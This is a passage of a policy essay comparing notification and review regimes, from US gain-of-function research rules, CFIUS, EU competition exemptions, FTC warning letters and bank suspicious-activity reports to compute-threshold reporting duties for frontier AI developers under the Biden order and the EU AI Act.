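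Every scientist who applies for federal life-science money must now state in writing whether the project falls into either gain-of-function group. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution assess its risks and benefits before applying. If the agency is interested, they prepare a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous. A single government-wide board then has 90 days, "to the extent practicable", to make a recommendation. The money is not released if the board is late, so scientists have to wait, as chemical companies do under the amended TSCA. Reviews can take 30 days instead of 90 in a public health or agricultural emergency, or where the work is critical to national security.

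The duty to report continues after the grant begins. If the work unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their projects are not covered. Grant recipients must agree that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue them under the False Claims Act for taking money while breaking the rules.

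The policy set deadlines of 18 October for establishing the board and 17 November for agencies' guidance to institutions. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says projects already flagged will stay paused until both the board and the guidance are in place.

### Vague rules and lost research

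Scientists had complained about the wording since the 2025 order, and the new policy did not satisfy them. Lipsitch, who had cautiously welcomed the order, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government meant to discourage all kinds of research related to infectious disease.

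The text supports the complaint about vagueness. The ban covers only projects that "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and a footnote tells readers to weigh these against any contribution to medicines or vaccines. Scientists therefore have to compare uncertain harms with uncertain benefits to learn whether the ban applies. The policy also lets agencies fund "potential" dangerous research after a review, but under its definition, a risk mitigation plan must not be a way to allow such research. The agencies' guidance could settle both points, though reviewers could still disagree about the same experiment.

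The clearest harm so far is to the projects NIH has paused. It paused 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so critics doubt that these projects carried the kind of risk the policy was meant to address. But drug-resistant tuberculosis is a serious danger, and an experiment that creates resistance could reasonably need review. NIH also paused some antibody research, a decision that is harder to defend if the scientists were not altering a pathogen.

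The American Society for Microbiology said that ending research in several of the broadly defined categories would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. Infectious disease experts gave a similar warning about preparedness to Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*

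The administration answers that the benefits of some experiments clearly do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do them anywhere. It also says that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons. That is only a partial answer, because much of the disputed research is basic science, and any medical use comes years later.

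Experts disagree about how useful gain-of-function research of concern has been. GAO interviewed eight, chosen to represent a range of views. Seven said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses. Seven also agreed that it can pose safety and security risks, but only one confidently attributed a particular outbreak, Covid-19, to it. Evidence this divided could justify a demanding review of each project, but it is weaker support for a ban when scientists cannot tell in advance what the ban covers.

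### Reporting under a ban

The policy has given reporting stronger consequences in government-funded research. Under the 2014 rules, a scientist who reported a worrying experiment could usually expect to negotiate a plan and carry on. Now a scientist who reports that an experiment has become dangerous must stop, and the funder is not allowed to keep supporting that work. NIH also no longer has to invent a growth limit for each grant, as it did for EcoHealth.

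But a scientist now has more to lose by reporting. A five-year ban deters scientists from knowingly hiding a result if an audit or a colleague is likely to reveal it. It works less well in borderline cases, where a scientist can honestly judge serious harm unlikely and an auditor may struggle to prove otherwise. Cautious scientists may avoid the whole field, and officials would then receive fewer notices without knowing whether dangerous work had stopped or moved elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service had warned in 2025 that a funding ban could push research into countries with fewer restrictions or into private companies.

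Outside federally funded projects, reporting has changed much less. Universities that receive federal life-science money must tell their main funding agency once a year about dangerous or potentially dangerous research that others pay for. The agency passes this information to the White House, but the policy still specifies no response. It encourages but does not require universities to prevent and stop dangerous work. Because the reports are annual, one can arrive months after an experiment has ended.

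Institutions without federal funding do not have to report, although ignoring the policy may count against them if they later apply for grants or contracts. The administration accepts that it needs legislation to stop dangerous research at every US institution. The Risky Research Review Act, which members of both houses introduced in 2025, would create a board with a binding vote on high-risk projects, but only on those proposed for federal funding.

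## How did voluntary notices of foreign investment acquire force?

For decades, foreign buyers of American companies had no general duty to report their plans, but many did so anyway. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which receives these notices, had no power to stop an investment when it began in 1975. In 1988 Congress let the president block foreign takeovers, including ones that had already closed. This gave companies a good reason to notify CFIUS before closing a deal, although the law still did not require it.

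### A committee without powers

In the mid-1970s, oil-exporting countries were buying large amounts of American shares and bonds, and some members of Congress suspected political motives. President Ford responded with an executive order creating CFIUS, a committee of officials from several departments, chaired by the Treasury. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, a Treasury memorandum stated that the committee was created to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions".

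Under the order, CFIUS was to monitor foreign investment and review cases that might have major implications for the national interest, but it could not block or restrict the investments. Some officials doubted that agencies could lawfully collect the data the order called for, and Congress settled the question with a statute in 1976. CFIUS met only ten times between 1975 and 1980.

In the 1980s CFIUS looked into more deals, mostly at the request of the Department of Defense, but officials had to find other ways to influence them. When a Japanese company tried to buy a specialty steel producer in 1983, the department classified the producer's metals, which went into military aircraft, and the buyer withdrew. The department was using a power meant for another purpose, and it worked only because the producer did military work.

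In 1986 the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu proposed to buy most of Fairchild Semiconductor, a pioneering California chipmaker. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a company with French roots, so the sale would have replaced one foreign owner with another. The secretaries of commerce and defense objected, and Fujitsu dropped its bid in March 1987. Political pressure had stopped this sale, but Congress worried that the government could not stop a determined buyer unless the president declared a national emergency or regulators found a breach of antitrust, environmental or securities law.

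### How the powers grew

The Exon-Florio amendment of 1988 gave the president a specific power to suspend or prohibit foreign takeovers. He could use it if he found credible evidence that the buyer might act to impair national security, and if other laws were inadequate to deal with the threat. An earlier draft had also protected "essential commerce", but Congress removed the phrase after the Reagan administration objected that it would bring economic policy into the reviews. President Reagan delegated the reviews to CFIUS and kept the final decision.

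The Treasury's 1991 regulations left notification essentially voluntary. But if companies did not notify the government of a deal, it could force a sale at any later time, and the Congressional Research Service gives this as the reason companies largely complied. President George H. W. Bush had already used the power to force a sale in 1990, when he ordered a Chinese state aerospace company to sell MAMCO, a Seattle maker of aircraft parts that it had acquired.

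The next major change followed a deal that CFIUS had approved. In 2006 Dubai Ports World, a state-owned company, was buying a British firm that ran operations at six American ports. Under a 1992 amendment, CFIUS had to investigate a purchase by a government-controlled buyer if it could affect national security. CFIUS decided within its initial 30-day review that this purchase could not affect national security, so it skipped the longer investigation. Many members of Congress thought the investigation was required, and after a public outcry the company sold the American operations.

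Congress then passed the Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007, which gave CFIUS itself a basis in statute. Senior officials now had to certify to Congress that a cleared deal left no unresolved security concerns, which made it harder to approve a sensitive deal without senior review. Congress could also ask for confidential briefings.

Concern about Chinese investment in technology companies led to the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFIUS Reform Under FIRRMA* (2020) explains. It extended reviews to some minority stakes and to property near military sites. It also introduced a short form, the declaration, and made filing mandatory for two groups of deals:

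- certain investments in companies that develop or make "critical technologies", a category based mainly on export controls that also includes the select agents of biosecurity law;
- purchases of a substantial interest in a company with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if a foreign government has a substantial interest in the buyer.

For other deals, filing is still voluntary, and the companies may notify CFIUS before or after closing. Most foreign buyers therefore have no mandatory waiting period like the one for mergers. CFIUS has 30 days to assess a declaration. For a full notice, it has 45 days, plus up to 45 more for an investigation, and the president then has 15 days to decide. CFIUS can clear a deal, negotiate or impose conditions, or refer it to the president, but only the president can prohibit it.

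### Why a company would volunteer

Only a company that files and gets clearance receives a "safe harbor". The government will not review its deal again unless, for example, the company made a material misstatement or materially broke an agreement with CFIUS.

Suppose a foreign company is buying an American sensor maker for $200 million. All figures are illustrative. Filing a voluntary notice costs $1 million in fees and delay. If the government objects before closing, the buyer loses another $10 million in wasted costs and lost profit. If the government forces a sale after closing, the buyer loses $80 million, because bidders know it has to sell. The buyer believes there is a 25% chance that CFIUS will find and examine the deal if nobody files.

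| Chance the government objects if CFIUS examines the deal | Expected cost of filing | Expected cost of not filing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1m + (20% × $10m) = $3m | 25% × 20% × $80m = $4m |
| 1% | $1m + (1% × $10m) = $1.1m | 25% × 1% × $80m = $0.2m |

With these numbers, filing is cheaper when the chance of an objection is above 10%, so buyers file only their sensitive deals. If buyers can judge their own risk, a voluntary scheme can spare officials many of the kind of harmless notices that merger reviewers have to read.

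The result depends heavily on how likely the buyer thinks discovery is. If the buyer put the chance at 10% instead of 25%, not filing would be cheaper however sensitive the deal was. The lack of a time limit makes discovery more likely, because a 5% chance each year adds up to about 26% over six years. If the government's power lapsed a year after closing, this buyer would have no financial reason to file. Any voluntary scheme, including the US framework for AI models, has to offer firms some comparable reason to take part.

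The calculation also depends on the buyer wanting to keep the business. A buyer that mainly wants the sensor designs could copy them within months, and a forced sale would not recover them. The financial threat is therefore weakest where a foreign government cares more about technology than profit, which is a good argument for making some filings mandatory.

The safe harbor also has to be dependable. In 2006 CFIUS cleared the French company Alcatel's purchase of Lucent on terms that let the committee reopen the case if the companies "materially fail to comply". Business groups objected that clearance would no longer be final. They had a point, but without such an exception a company could make promises to get clearance and then break them.

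### The notices and the hunt for missing ones

The table's figures come from CFIUS, except the 2024 figures for unnotified deals, which come from Torres Trade Law, and the 2024 share of notices with conditions, which comes from Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full notices | 209 | 207 |
| Declarations | 116 | 140 |
| Investigations after the first review | 116 | 114 |
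| Share of notices with mitigation measures or conditions | 9% | 12% |
| Official inquiries into unnotified deals | 76 | 62 |
| Filings requested for unnotified deals | 12 | 9 |
| Presidential decisions | 2 | 2 |

Only 51 of the 140 declarations in 2025 were mandatory. More than half of the full notices led to an investigation, whereas about 2% of eligible merger filings lead to a second request. These rates are not strictly comparable, partly because many easy foreign investments are filed as short-form declarations. Still, the difference is what one would expect if companies with harmless deals often don't file.

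CFIUS cleared 15 of the 2025 notices under mitigation agreements. Such an agreement might keep certain data in the United States, restrict the investor's access to technology, or put a government-approved security officer in the company. At the end of the year CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits in 2025. Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* gives 79 for 2024.

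Companies withdrew 61 of the 207 notices and filed 51 of them again. In most cases CFIUS had told the companies that the deal posed a security risk, and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's terms. A new filing starts a new review period, much as FDA's letters about incomplete drug applications did before 1962. Companies agree to refile because they may otherwise be referred to the president. Government shutdowns also pause the deadlines, so CFIUS does not lose its chance to object when its staff cannot work.

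Officials use tips, news reports, commercial databases and classified intelligence to find deals for which nobody has filed a notice. In 2025 they identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90 to decide which to pursue, opened 62 official inquiries and asked for nine filings. In two other cases the companies filed after hearing from officials but before receiving a formal request.

Morgan Lewis' *CFIUS Annual Report for 2024* (2025) judged that CFIUS was better equipped than ever to find unfiled deals. The lower numbers a year later do not necessarily contradict this, because Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes the fall in inquiries partly to the long government shutdown. Nine requests may also be enough to persuade many other companies to file. But CFIUS cannot count the sensitive deals it never found, so nobody knows whether the chance of discovery is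 high enough to make filing worthwhile.

### The Ralls wind farms

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies set up to build wind farms in Oregon. It planned to use turbines made by a Chinese affiliate. The sites were near a US Navy installation, and Ralls had not sought clearance before buying. CFIUS found a threat to national security, stopped construction and restricted Ralls's access to the sites. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

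Ralls sued because the government had not let it see or answer the evidence. By statute, the president's actions and findings in these cases "shall not be subject to judicial review". In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014), Judge Henderson of the D.C. Circuit held that courts could still decide whether the process had been constitutional. According to Wakeman's *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (2014), this was the first time a federal court had considered what due process requires of CFIUS reviews.

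The court ruled that Ralls acquired full property rights under state law when it completed the purchase. Ralls did not give up those rights by failing to seek approval first, and the government could not weaken them by warning that it might later undo such deals. A company that doesn't file can still lose its purchase, but it keeps its right to a fair procedure.

The D.C. Circuit ruled that the government had to give Ralls the unclassified evidence behind the president's decision and a chance to respond, according to Justia's summary, *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014). Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp v CFIUS May Provide a Peek* reports that before the ruling, the government had no duty to explain its reasons and typically did not.

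The ruling was a limited gain for investors. The government may still withhold classified evidence, which may be the most important evidence in a security case. JD Supra's *Ralls Case* notes that the court also left open whether officials could withhold some material under executive privilege. Judges still may not decide whether the wind farms threatened the Navy. Defenders can argue that judges are poorly placed to second-guess intelligence assessments and that voters can hold a president responsible. Those are reasonable arguments for leaving the final judgment about risk to the president, but weak reasons to deny a company the chance to correct factual errors.

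### Secrecy and political use

CFIUS must keep almost everything companies tell it confidential, including the fact that they filed. Critics object that outsiders cannot check whether it treats similar deals alike. But in a voluntary scheme, companies would be less willing to describe their technology and plans if competitors could read the notice. Congress receives a classified report, and the president must announce a decision publicly, but neither helps a new investor learn how CFIUS handled earlier cases.

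Critics also worry that presidents can use the process for political or economic ends, because Congress never closely defined national security. Companies often accept CFIUS's conditions or abandon a deal to avoid a presidential order, so the number of presidential decisions understates the committee's influence. In the ten years to 2025, companies filed 2,263 notices and presidents made only nine decisions, a record CFIUS's defenders can cite. In 2025, companies abandoned seven deals after CFIUS found no adequate conditions or proposed terms they would not accept.

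Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel is the most awkward recent case for defenders of the review power. Joe Biden and Donald Trump both opposed it during the 2024 election campaign. Biden prohibited it in January 2025, and Trump ordered a new review and allowed it that June under a security agreement. The new conditions may have removed a real risk, or Trump may simply have wanted a different result. Most of the evidence that could settle this is secret, and the courts cannot review either president's judgment.

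## What happens when notices outnumber reviewers?

CFIUS receives few enough notices for its staff to study each one. Some other agencies have had the legal power they needed but received too many notices to use it. The clearest case is the European Commission. For about forty years, it alone could exempt restrictive business agreements from the European ban on them, and it formally decided only a small fraction of the cases it received.

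### The flood of 1962

Article 85 of the treaty that founded the European Economic Community (now Article 101 of a later treaty) prohibited agreements between companies that restricted competition and affected trade between member states, and made them automatically void. But Article 85(3) allowed exceptions for agreements with enough economic benefit. For example, a manufacturer might promise one dealer the exclusive right to sell its products in France. That limits competition between dealers but may also persuade the dealer to invest in promoting the products.

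Regulation 17, adopted in 1962, gave the Commission alone the power to grant these exemptions. According to the European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999), companies did not have to notify their agreements, but they could not get an exemption without doing so. An exemption could apply from the date of the notice but no earlier. Notifying also normally protected a company from fines. A company that was unsure about an agreement therefore had good reason to notify it, and the main drawback was the work of preparing the notice.

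Companies also sometimes notified agreements merely to delay national investigations, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2002). Once the Commission opened proceedings, national competition authorities lost jurisdiction over the agreement and national courts could suspend their cases.

In 1961 the Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, warned that the paperwork could keep the Commission from examining agreements properly. The problem was worst at the start, because companies had to notify existing agreements as well as new ones. An amendment, available on EUR-Lex, set the deadline for existing agreements at 1 November 1962, or 1 February 1963 for those between only two companies. By 1967 the Commission had accumulated 37,450 cases.

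To grant a formal exemption, the Commission had to investigate, publish a notice inviting comments, consult a committee of national officials, make a decision and publish the result. By 1999 it had to publish both the notice and the result in 11 languages. It then had roughly 153 officials to investigate mergers, restrictive agreements and abuses of market power. From 1988 to 1998, only about 6% of the cases it closed ended in a formal decision.

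### Comfort letters and block exemptions

In the early 1970s the Commission's staff began answering companies with "comfort letters". A director in the competition department wrote that the agreement did not appear to fall under the prohibition, or that it qualified for an exemption. This avoided most of the translation, publication and consultation. By 1999 the staff were sending 150 to 200 letters a year, and over 90% of notifications ended either with a letter or with the staff closing the file. Clearing the cases pending in 1967 by letter alone would have taken about two centuries at that rate.

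Comfort letters were popular but had limited legal value. The European Court of Justice held in 1980 that they did not bind national courts, which could treat them only as one fact to consider. Even if a company notified its agreement and got a favourable letter, a national court could still declare the agreement void. Competitors also rarely had a chance to comment before the Commission sent a letter.

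Block exemptions did more to reduce the number of notices. Each of these regulations describes a category of agreements, such as franchises or joint research, and exempts every agreement in it that meets set conditions. Companies can check the conditions themselves and don't need to notify agreements that meet them. By 1999 there were eight such regulations, and the European Commission credited them with a considerable reduction in individual applications. It had also announced in 1970 that it would not treat agreements with negligible effects as prohibited.

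Block exemptions also had a drawback. The early ones listed the clauses they allowed, so companies wrote their contracts to fit the list. The Commission admitted that this had a "straight-jacket effect". It planned to replace these exemptions with broader ones that would cover all clauses except those on a prohibited list, for companies below a certain market share.

### Why the Commission gave up its monopoly

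These measures brought the number of notices under control, but notices and complaints still determined most of the Commission's work. Only 13% of the cases it registered from 1988 to 1998 began on its own initiative. Companies that secretly fix prices almost never notify their agreements, because they have no realistic hope of an exemption. In more than 35 years, the Commission made only nine decisions prohibiting a notified agreement that nobody had complained about.

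The figure of nine makes the system look worse than it was. It leaves out prohibitions that followed a complaint, and it cannot include agreements that companies rewrote because they expected the Commission to read them. But it is still very low for a system that collected tens of thousands of notices in its first few years.

The European Commission considered several ways to save the notification system. Letting national authorities grant exemptions would have spread the notices among more offices without reducing their number. A simpler procedure would have attracted more notices, because companies would prefer a quick binding decision to a comfort letter. Tacit approval after six months, which already applied to some agreements just outside the block exemptions, would also have attracted more notices, and the Commission lacked the staff to review large numbers of agreements before the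 deadline.

The European Union was also about to admit many new members. The Commission called prior authorisation by a single body "completely unsustainable" in a larger Community, in the explanation of its proposal published by EU Monitor. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) abolished the system from May 2004. An agreement that meets the conditions for an exception is now lawful from the start, without a decision. Companies judge for themselves whether their agreements meet the conditions, and the Commission, national authorities and national courts can check their judgment later. The regulation also gave the Commission stronger tools to detect and address violations, according to its five-year review (European Commission, 2009).

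Companies lost the chance to get a binding answer in advance. The Commission replied that decades of decisions had made the rules clear, and that companies could now enforce a lawful agreement immediately instead of waiting for an exemption. This is convincing for ordinary distribution contracts, especially since most companies had received only a comfort letter, but less so for new kinds of agreements. The Commission planned to issue occasional decisions approving agreements that raised new questions.

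The reform also created a risk that courts and authorities in different countries would interpret the same rule differently. To limit that risk, the Commission wanted to keep the power to take over cases from national authorities.

Officials also stopped learning about agreements before the agreements could do harm. The Commission had wanted to keep prior notification for joint ventures in which companies combine production and invest heavily, because these are hard to undo. It thus thought checking afterwards was enough for most agreements but not for those that resemble mergers.

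### The FTC's warning letters

US merger control normally handles large numbers of notices well, because few deals get a second request. But reported transactions rose from 1,637 in fiscal 2020 to 3,520 in fiscal 2021, according to the FTC and DOJ. The share that received a second request fell from 3.0% to 1.9%, and then to 1.6% in 2022. The number of second requests still rose by roughly a third in 2021, but the agencies could not keep pace with the filings.

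In 2021 the FTC also suspended early termination, which lets companies close a harmless deal before the 30-day waiting period ends. It cited the change of administration and the volume of filings, according to Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump*. Noah Phillips, then a Republican commissioner, disagreed with the suspension. In FTCWatch's *Getting candid with Noah Phillips*, he described early termination as an opportunity for triage, because it let deals that worried nobody go ahead sooner. Suspending it saved staff the work of granting requests but gave them no more time for the difficult deals.

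That August the FTC announced that it was sending form letters to companies whose deals it could not fully investigate in time. The letters said that the agency's investigation remained open and that companies that closed their deals did so "at their own risk". The Day's *Pfizer, Thermo Fisher among 200 companies warned by FTC over acquisitions* reported that the agency sent at least 204 letters between June 2021 and July 2022. The buyer and the seller usually file separately, so the letters probably covered about a hundred deals.

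These letters cannot extend the waiting period, require documents or stop a deal. Steptoe pointed out in *The FTC Inserts More Uncertainty into the HSR Review Process* (2021) that they also add nothing to the FTC's existing right to sue later. Paul, Weiss advised clients in *FTC Now Sending Warning Letters When It Does Not Finish Merger Reviews* (2021) that the letters did not in themselves make such a lawsuit more likely.

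The FTC could have made companies wait by sending them a second request, but then it would have had to read the answers, and it was short of staff. The letter took almost no effort to send, so companies could infer little from it about whether the agency would pursue them.

A letter could still have some practical effect, since a cautious buyer might delay closing or a lender might ask for better terms. But two days after receiving its letter, Pfizer announced that it had completed its $6.7 billion purchase of Arena Pharmaceuticals. The other three deals The Day could identify also closed soon afterwards, and by the spring of 2024 the FTC had not tried to break up any merger whose parties had received a letter. The similar threat from CFIUS is more credible, because CFIUS has led presidents to force sales.

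Phillips said that some companies received letters although the FTC had not begun to investigate their deals. Republican staff on the House Judiciary Committee later reported testimony from FTC managers that investigations did not continue after the letters went out. An FTC spokesman defended the letters as a way to give businesses clarity and remind them that the agency would watch for anticompetitive conduct after a deal. The letters made clear that the end of the waiting period was not an approval, but the FTC could have told every company this in a sentence on its website.

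Rinner (2025), then a senior official in DOJ's Antitrust Division, said in a June 2025 speech (*DAAG Bill Rinner's Remarks to the GW-Milbank Antitrust Salon*) that the Division would not send such letters. Early termination had returned that February on a smaller scale. Ciani-Dausch and colleagues count 265 grants in the last seven months of fiscal 2025, compared with about 1,100 to 1,200 a year from 2016 to 2019.

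### Millions of suspicious transactions

Unlike companies that want an exemption, banks gain nothing from notifying but risk a fine if they don't. US law requires them to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, when a transaction may involve money laundering or another crime. According to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), FinCEN received 4.8 million of these reports that year, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. It also received 21.5 million reports of cash transactions over $10,000, which banks must file whether or not they suspect anything.

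Nobody has a good figure for the share of suspicious activity reports that investigators use. FinCEN's review lists 20,132 reports from fiscal 2025 that named subjects of FBI investigations in five major programmes, or about 0.4% of the year's total. That count leaves out every other agency and any use in later years. Authorised users made over 63 million searches of FinCEN's data, including the cash reports, but those searches may not have found anything useful. In a FinCEN survey, 86% of respondents said the data had helped open a new investigation or examination, though FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's value.

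In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases that the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators opened had at least one bank report or similar filing about the main subject, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with such a filing. This suggests that the reports are more useful for looking up people already under suspicion than for finding new suspects. A large volume of reports is less of a problem when officials can search them as needed than when they have to notice each one as it arrives.

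Takáts (2006) explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* how fines can make banks' reports of suspected money laundering less informative. In his model, a bank sees an imperfect signal about each transaction and decides whether to report it. The bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that the government later proves was laundering, but pays nothing if it reports an innocent customer.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transactions involve laundering, and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time for both innocent and guilty transactions. The bank flags 90 guilty transactions and 990 innocent ones. If it reports only the flagged transactions, one report in 12 involves laundering. If it reports every transaction, one in 100 does, and the government learns nothing from the fact that the bank filed a report.

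The bank will report even a transaction that looks innocent if the expected fine is greater than the cost of a report. In Takáts's notation, this happens when the fine exceeds *c* / (*β₀* × *I₀*), where *c* is the cost of a report, *β₀* is the probability that an innocent-looking transaction is laundering, and *I₀* is the probability that the government discovers laundering that the bank did not report. In the example, *β₀* is one in 892. If a report costs $50 and the government would discover 5% of unreported laundering, any fine above $892,000 makes it cheaper for the bank to report everything. The fines that Takáts cites for three banks ranged from $24 million to $50 million.

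Takáts therefore recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks pay part of the cost of reporting innocent customers. Surprisingly, he also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will then investigate more, which raises the bank's chance of getting caught, so an unchanged fine could push the bank into reporting everything.

The evidence for the model is suggestive. US fines and reports rose steeply after 1996, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But prosecutors may have had other priorities, especially after the September 2001 attacks. The model also assumes that a bank can only report or stay silent, whereas real reports include a written explanation that can help officials rank them.

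Evidence from Italy also shows that pressure on banks does not have to reduce the quality of their reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used difference-in-differences to compare reporting before and after inspectors visited banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. An inspector can examine how a bank chooses what to report, while a fine for a missed case mainly gives the bank a reason to report more.

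### Sorting the notices

Hiring more reviewers can clear a backlog, but it won't fully solve the problem if companies respond to faster decisions by filing more notices. The European Commission objected to simplifying its own procedure for this reason. This problem matters less where the law fixes who must file, as it does for mergers and new chemicals, so more staff would probably reduce EPA's backlog more than they would have reduced the Commission's under Regulation 17.

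Block exemptions worked better because they removed harmless agreements before anyone had to read them. They also had an advantage over the higher US merger threshold of 2001, which exempted deals by size alone, because they could deny exemption to agreements with the clauses most likely to cause harm. But to write a block exemption, officials need to know which clauses those are, and the Commission learned much of this from years of notices. A regulator in a new field such as frontier AI may therefore have to accept some overload at first.

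When officials need to keep receiving every notice, they can at least decide quickly which ones deserve attention. Early termination did this for mergers. For bank reports, the IRS says that teams of investigators in 94 federal court districts meet regularly to choose the useful ones and assign them to an agency. The teams seized assets worth $385.4 million from fiscal 2023 to 2025. Sorting can therefore produce results, but the seizure total doesn't show how many good leads the teams missed.

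Telling notifiers which notices were useful also helps. A bank that never hears back has no reason to stop filing unneeded reports, and the fines encourage it to continue. In March 2025, IRS investigators announced a feedback programme for banks. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) found that ten filers accounted for about 45% of all suspicious activity reports, so officials could influence nearly half the volume by talking to ten institutions.

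## What must frontier AI developers report, and what can the recipient do?

FinCEN receives millions of reports a year from banks. An agency that receives notices about frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, hears from perhaps a dozen companies, so it should have time to read everything they send. Whether the notices are useful depends on what the companies must disclose and what the agency may do next. The US government, the European Union and several American states have answered those questions very differently since 2023. But they decide who must report in much the same way, by the amount of computation used to train a model.

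### Counting operations

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running large amounts of text through it. As a rule of thumb, this takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), two to run the text through the model and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 405 billion by 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the figure Meta published. That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10²⁵ but well under the American one of 10²⁶. A model of the same size would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

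A company with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Each chip is capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the company gets 40% of that speed in practice, the chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and the run takes 2.5 million seconds.

A company can do this calculation before it starts training, and an agency can check the result against the number of chips and the length of the run. Tests of a model's abilities can't be run until the model exists. But the threshold measures the computation used in training, and a developer with better methods can get the same abilities from fewer operations. At a hearing in August 2026, Kyla Guru of the AI company Anthropic told California legislators that one of its models involved in recent security incidents was not a frontier model. She asked whether the threshold should be lower,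 according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) together with the original run, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. The state's technology department also recommends changes to the threshold each year, though the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* doubts that the department can always persuade the legislature to adopt them.

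### The federal duty of 2023

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies had to describe their training plans, their security measures and who held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model). They also had to give the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them as well.

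Congress had not passed a law requiring any of this. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government collect information about industries important to national defence. Wilfully refusing to answer is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Critics objected that Congress had written the Act to secure military supplies. Defenders could point out that Commerce had long used it to survey suppliers, and that the order required only a survey. The government had to borrow authority even to request a notice, whereas earlier agencies had usually borrowed it to act on one.

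In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, companies would have reported any training run above the threshold that they were conducting or planned to begin within six months. The department would then have sent them questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. A quarterly schedule is slow for this industry, because a company that decided on a 29-day run in early January could have finished it before the quarter's report was due.

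The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to require reports, and the department later ran a pilot survey. But Commerce never published an account of what the companies sent, so outsiders cannot tell how many training runs were disclosed or whether any test results worried officials. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished its rule.

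Suppose a company had reported tests in which its new model gave real help with making a biological weapon. Commerce could have demanded more details and warned other agencies, but it had no protocol for responding to such a report and no standard for deciding that the model was too dangerous. The Defense Production Act's survey power would not have let it delay the release or stop the training, so officials would have had to persuade the company or find another law. The scheme was still stronger than the voluntary notices in the June 2026 executive order, because it had real consequences for companies that refused to answer.

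### Europe's notice, and the powers behind it

Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore come before training ends, or even before it begins. Models above the threshold are presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. The company may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if no one has notified it about the model.

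Designation brings duties to test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their general safety framework and, by the time they release a model, a report on its risks and why they consider them acceptable. They must send a first report of a serious incident within:

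- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

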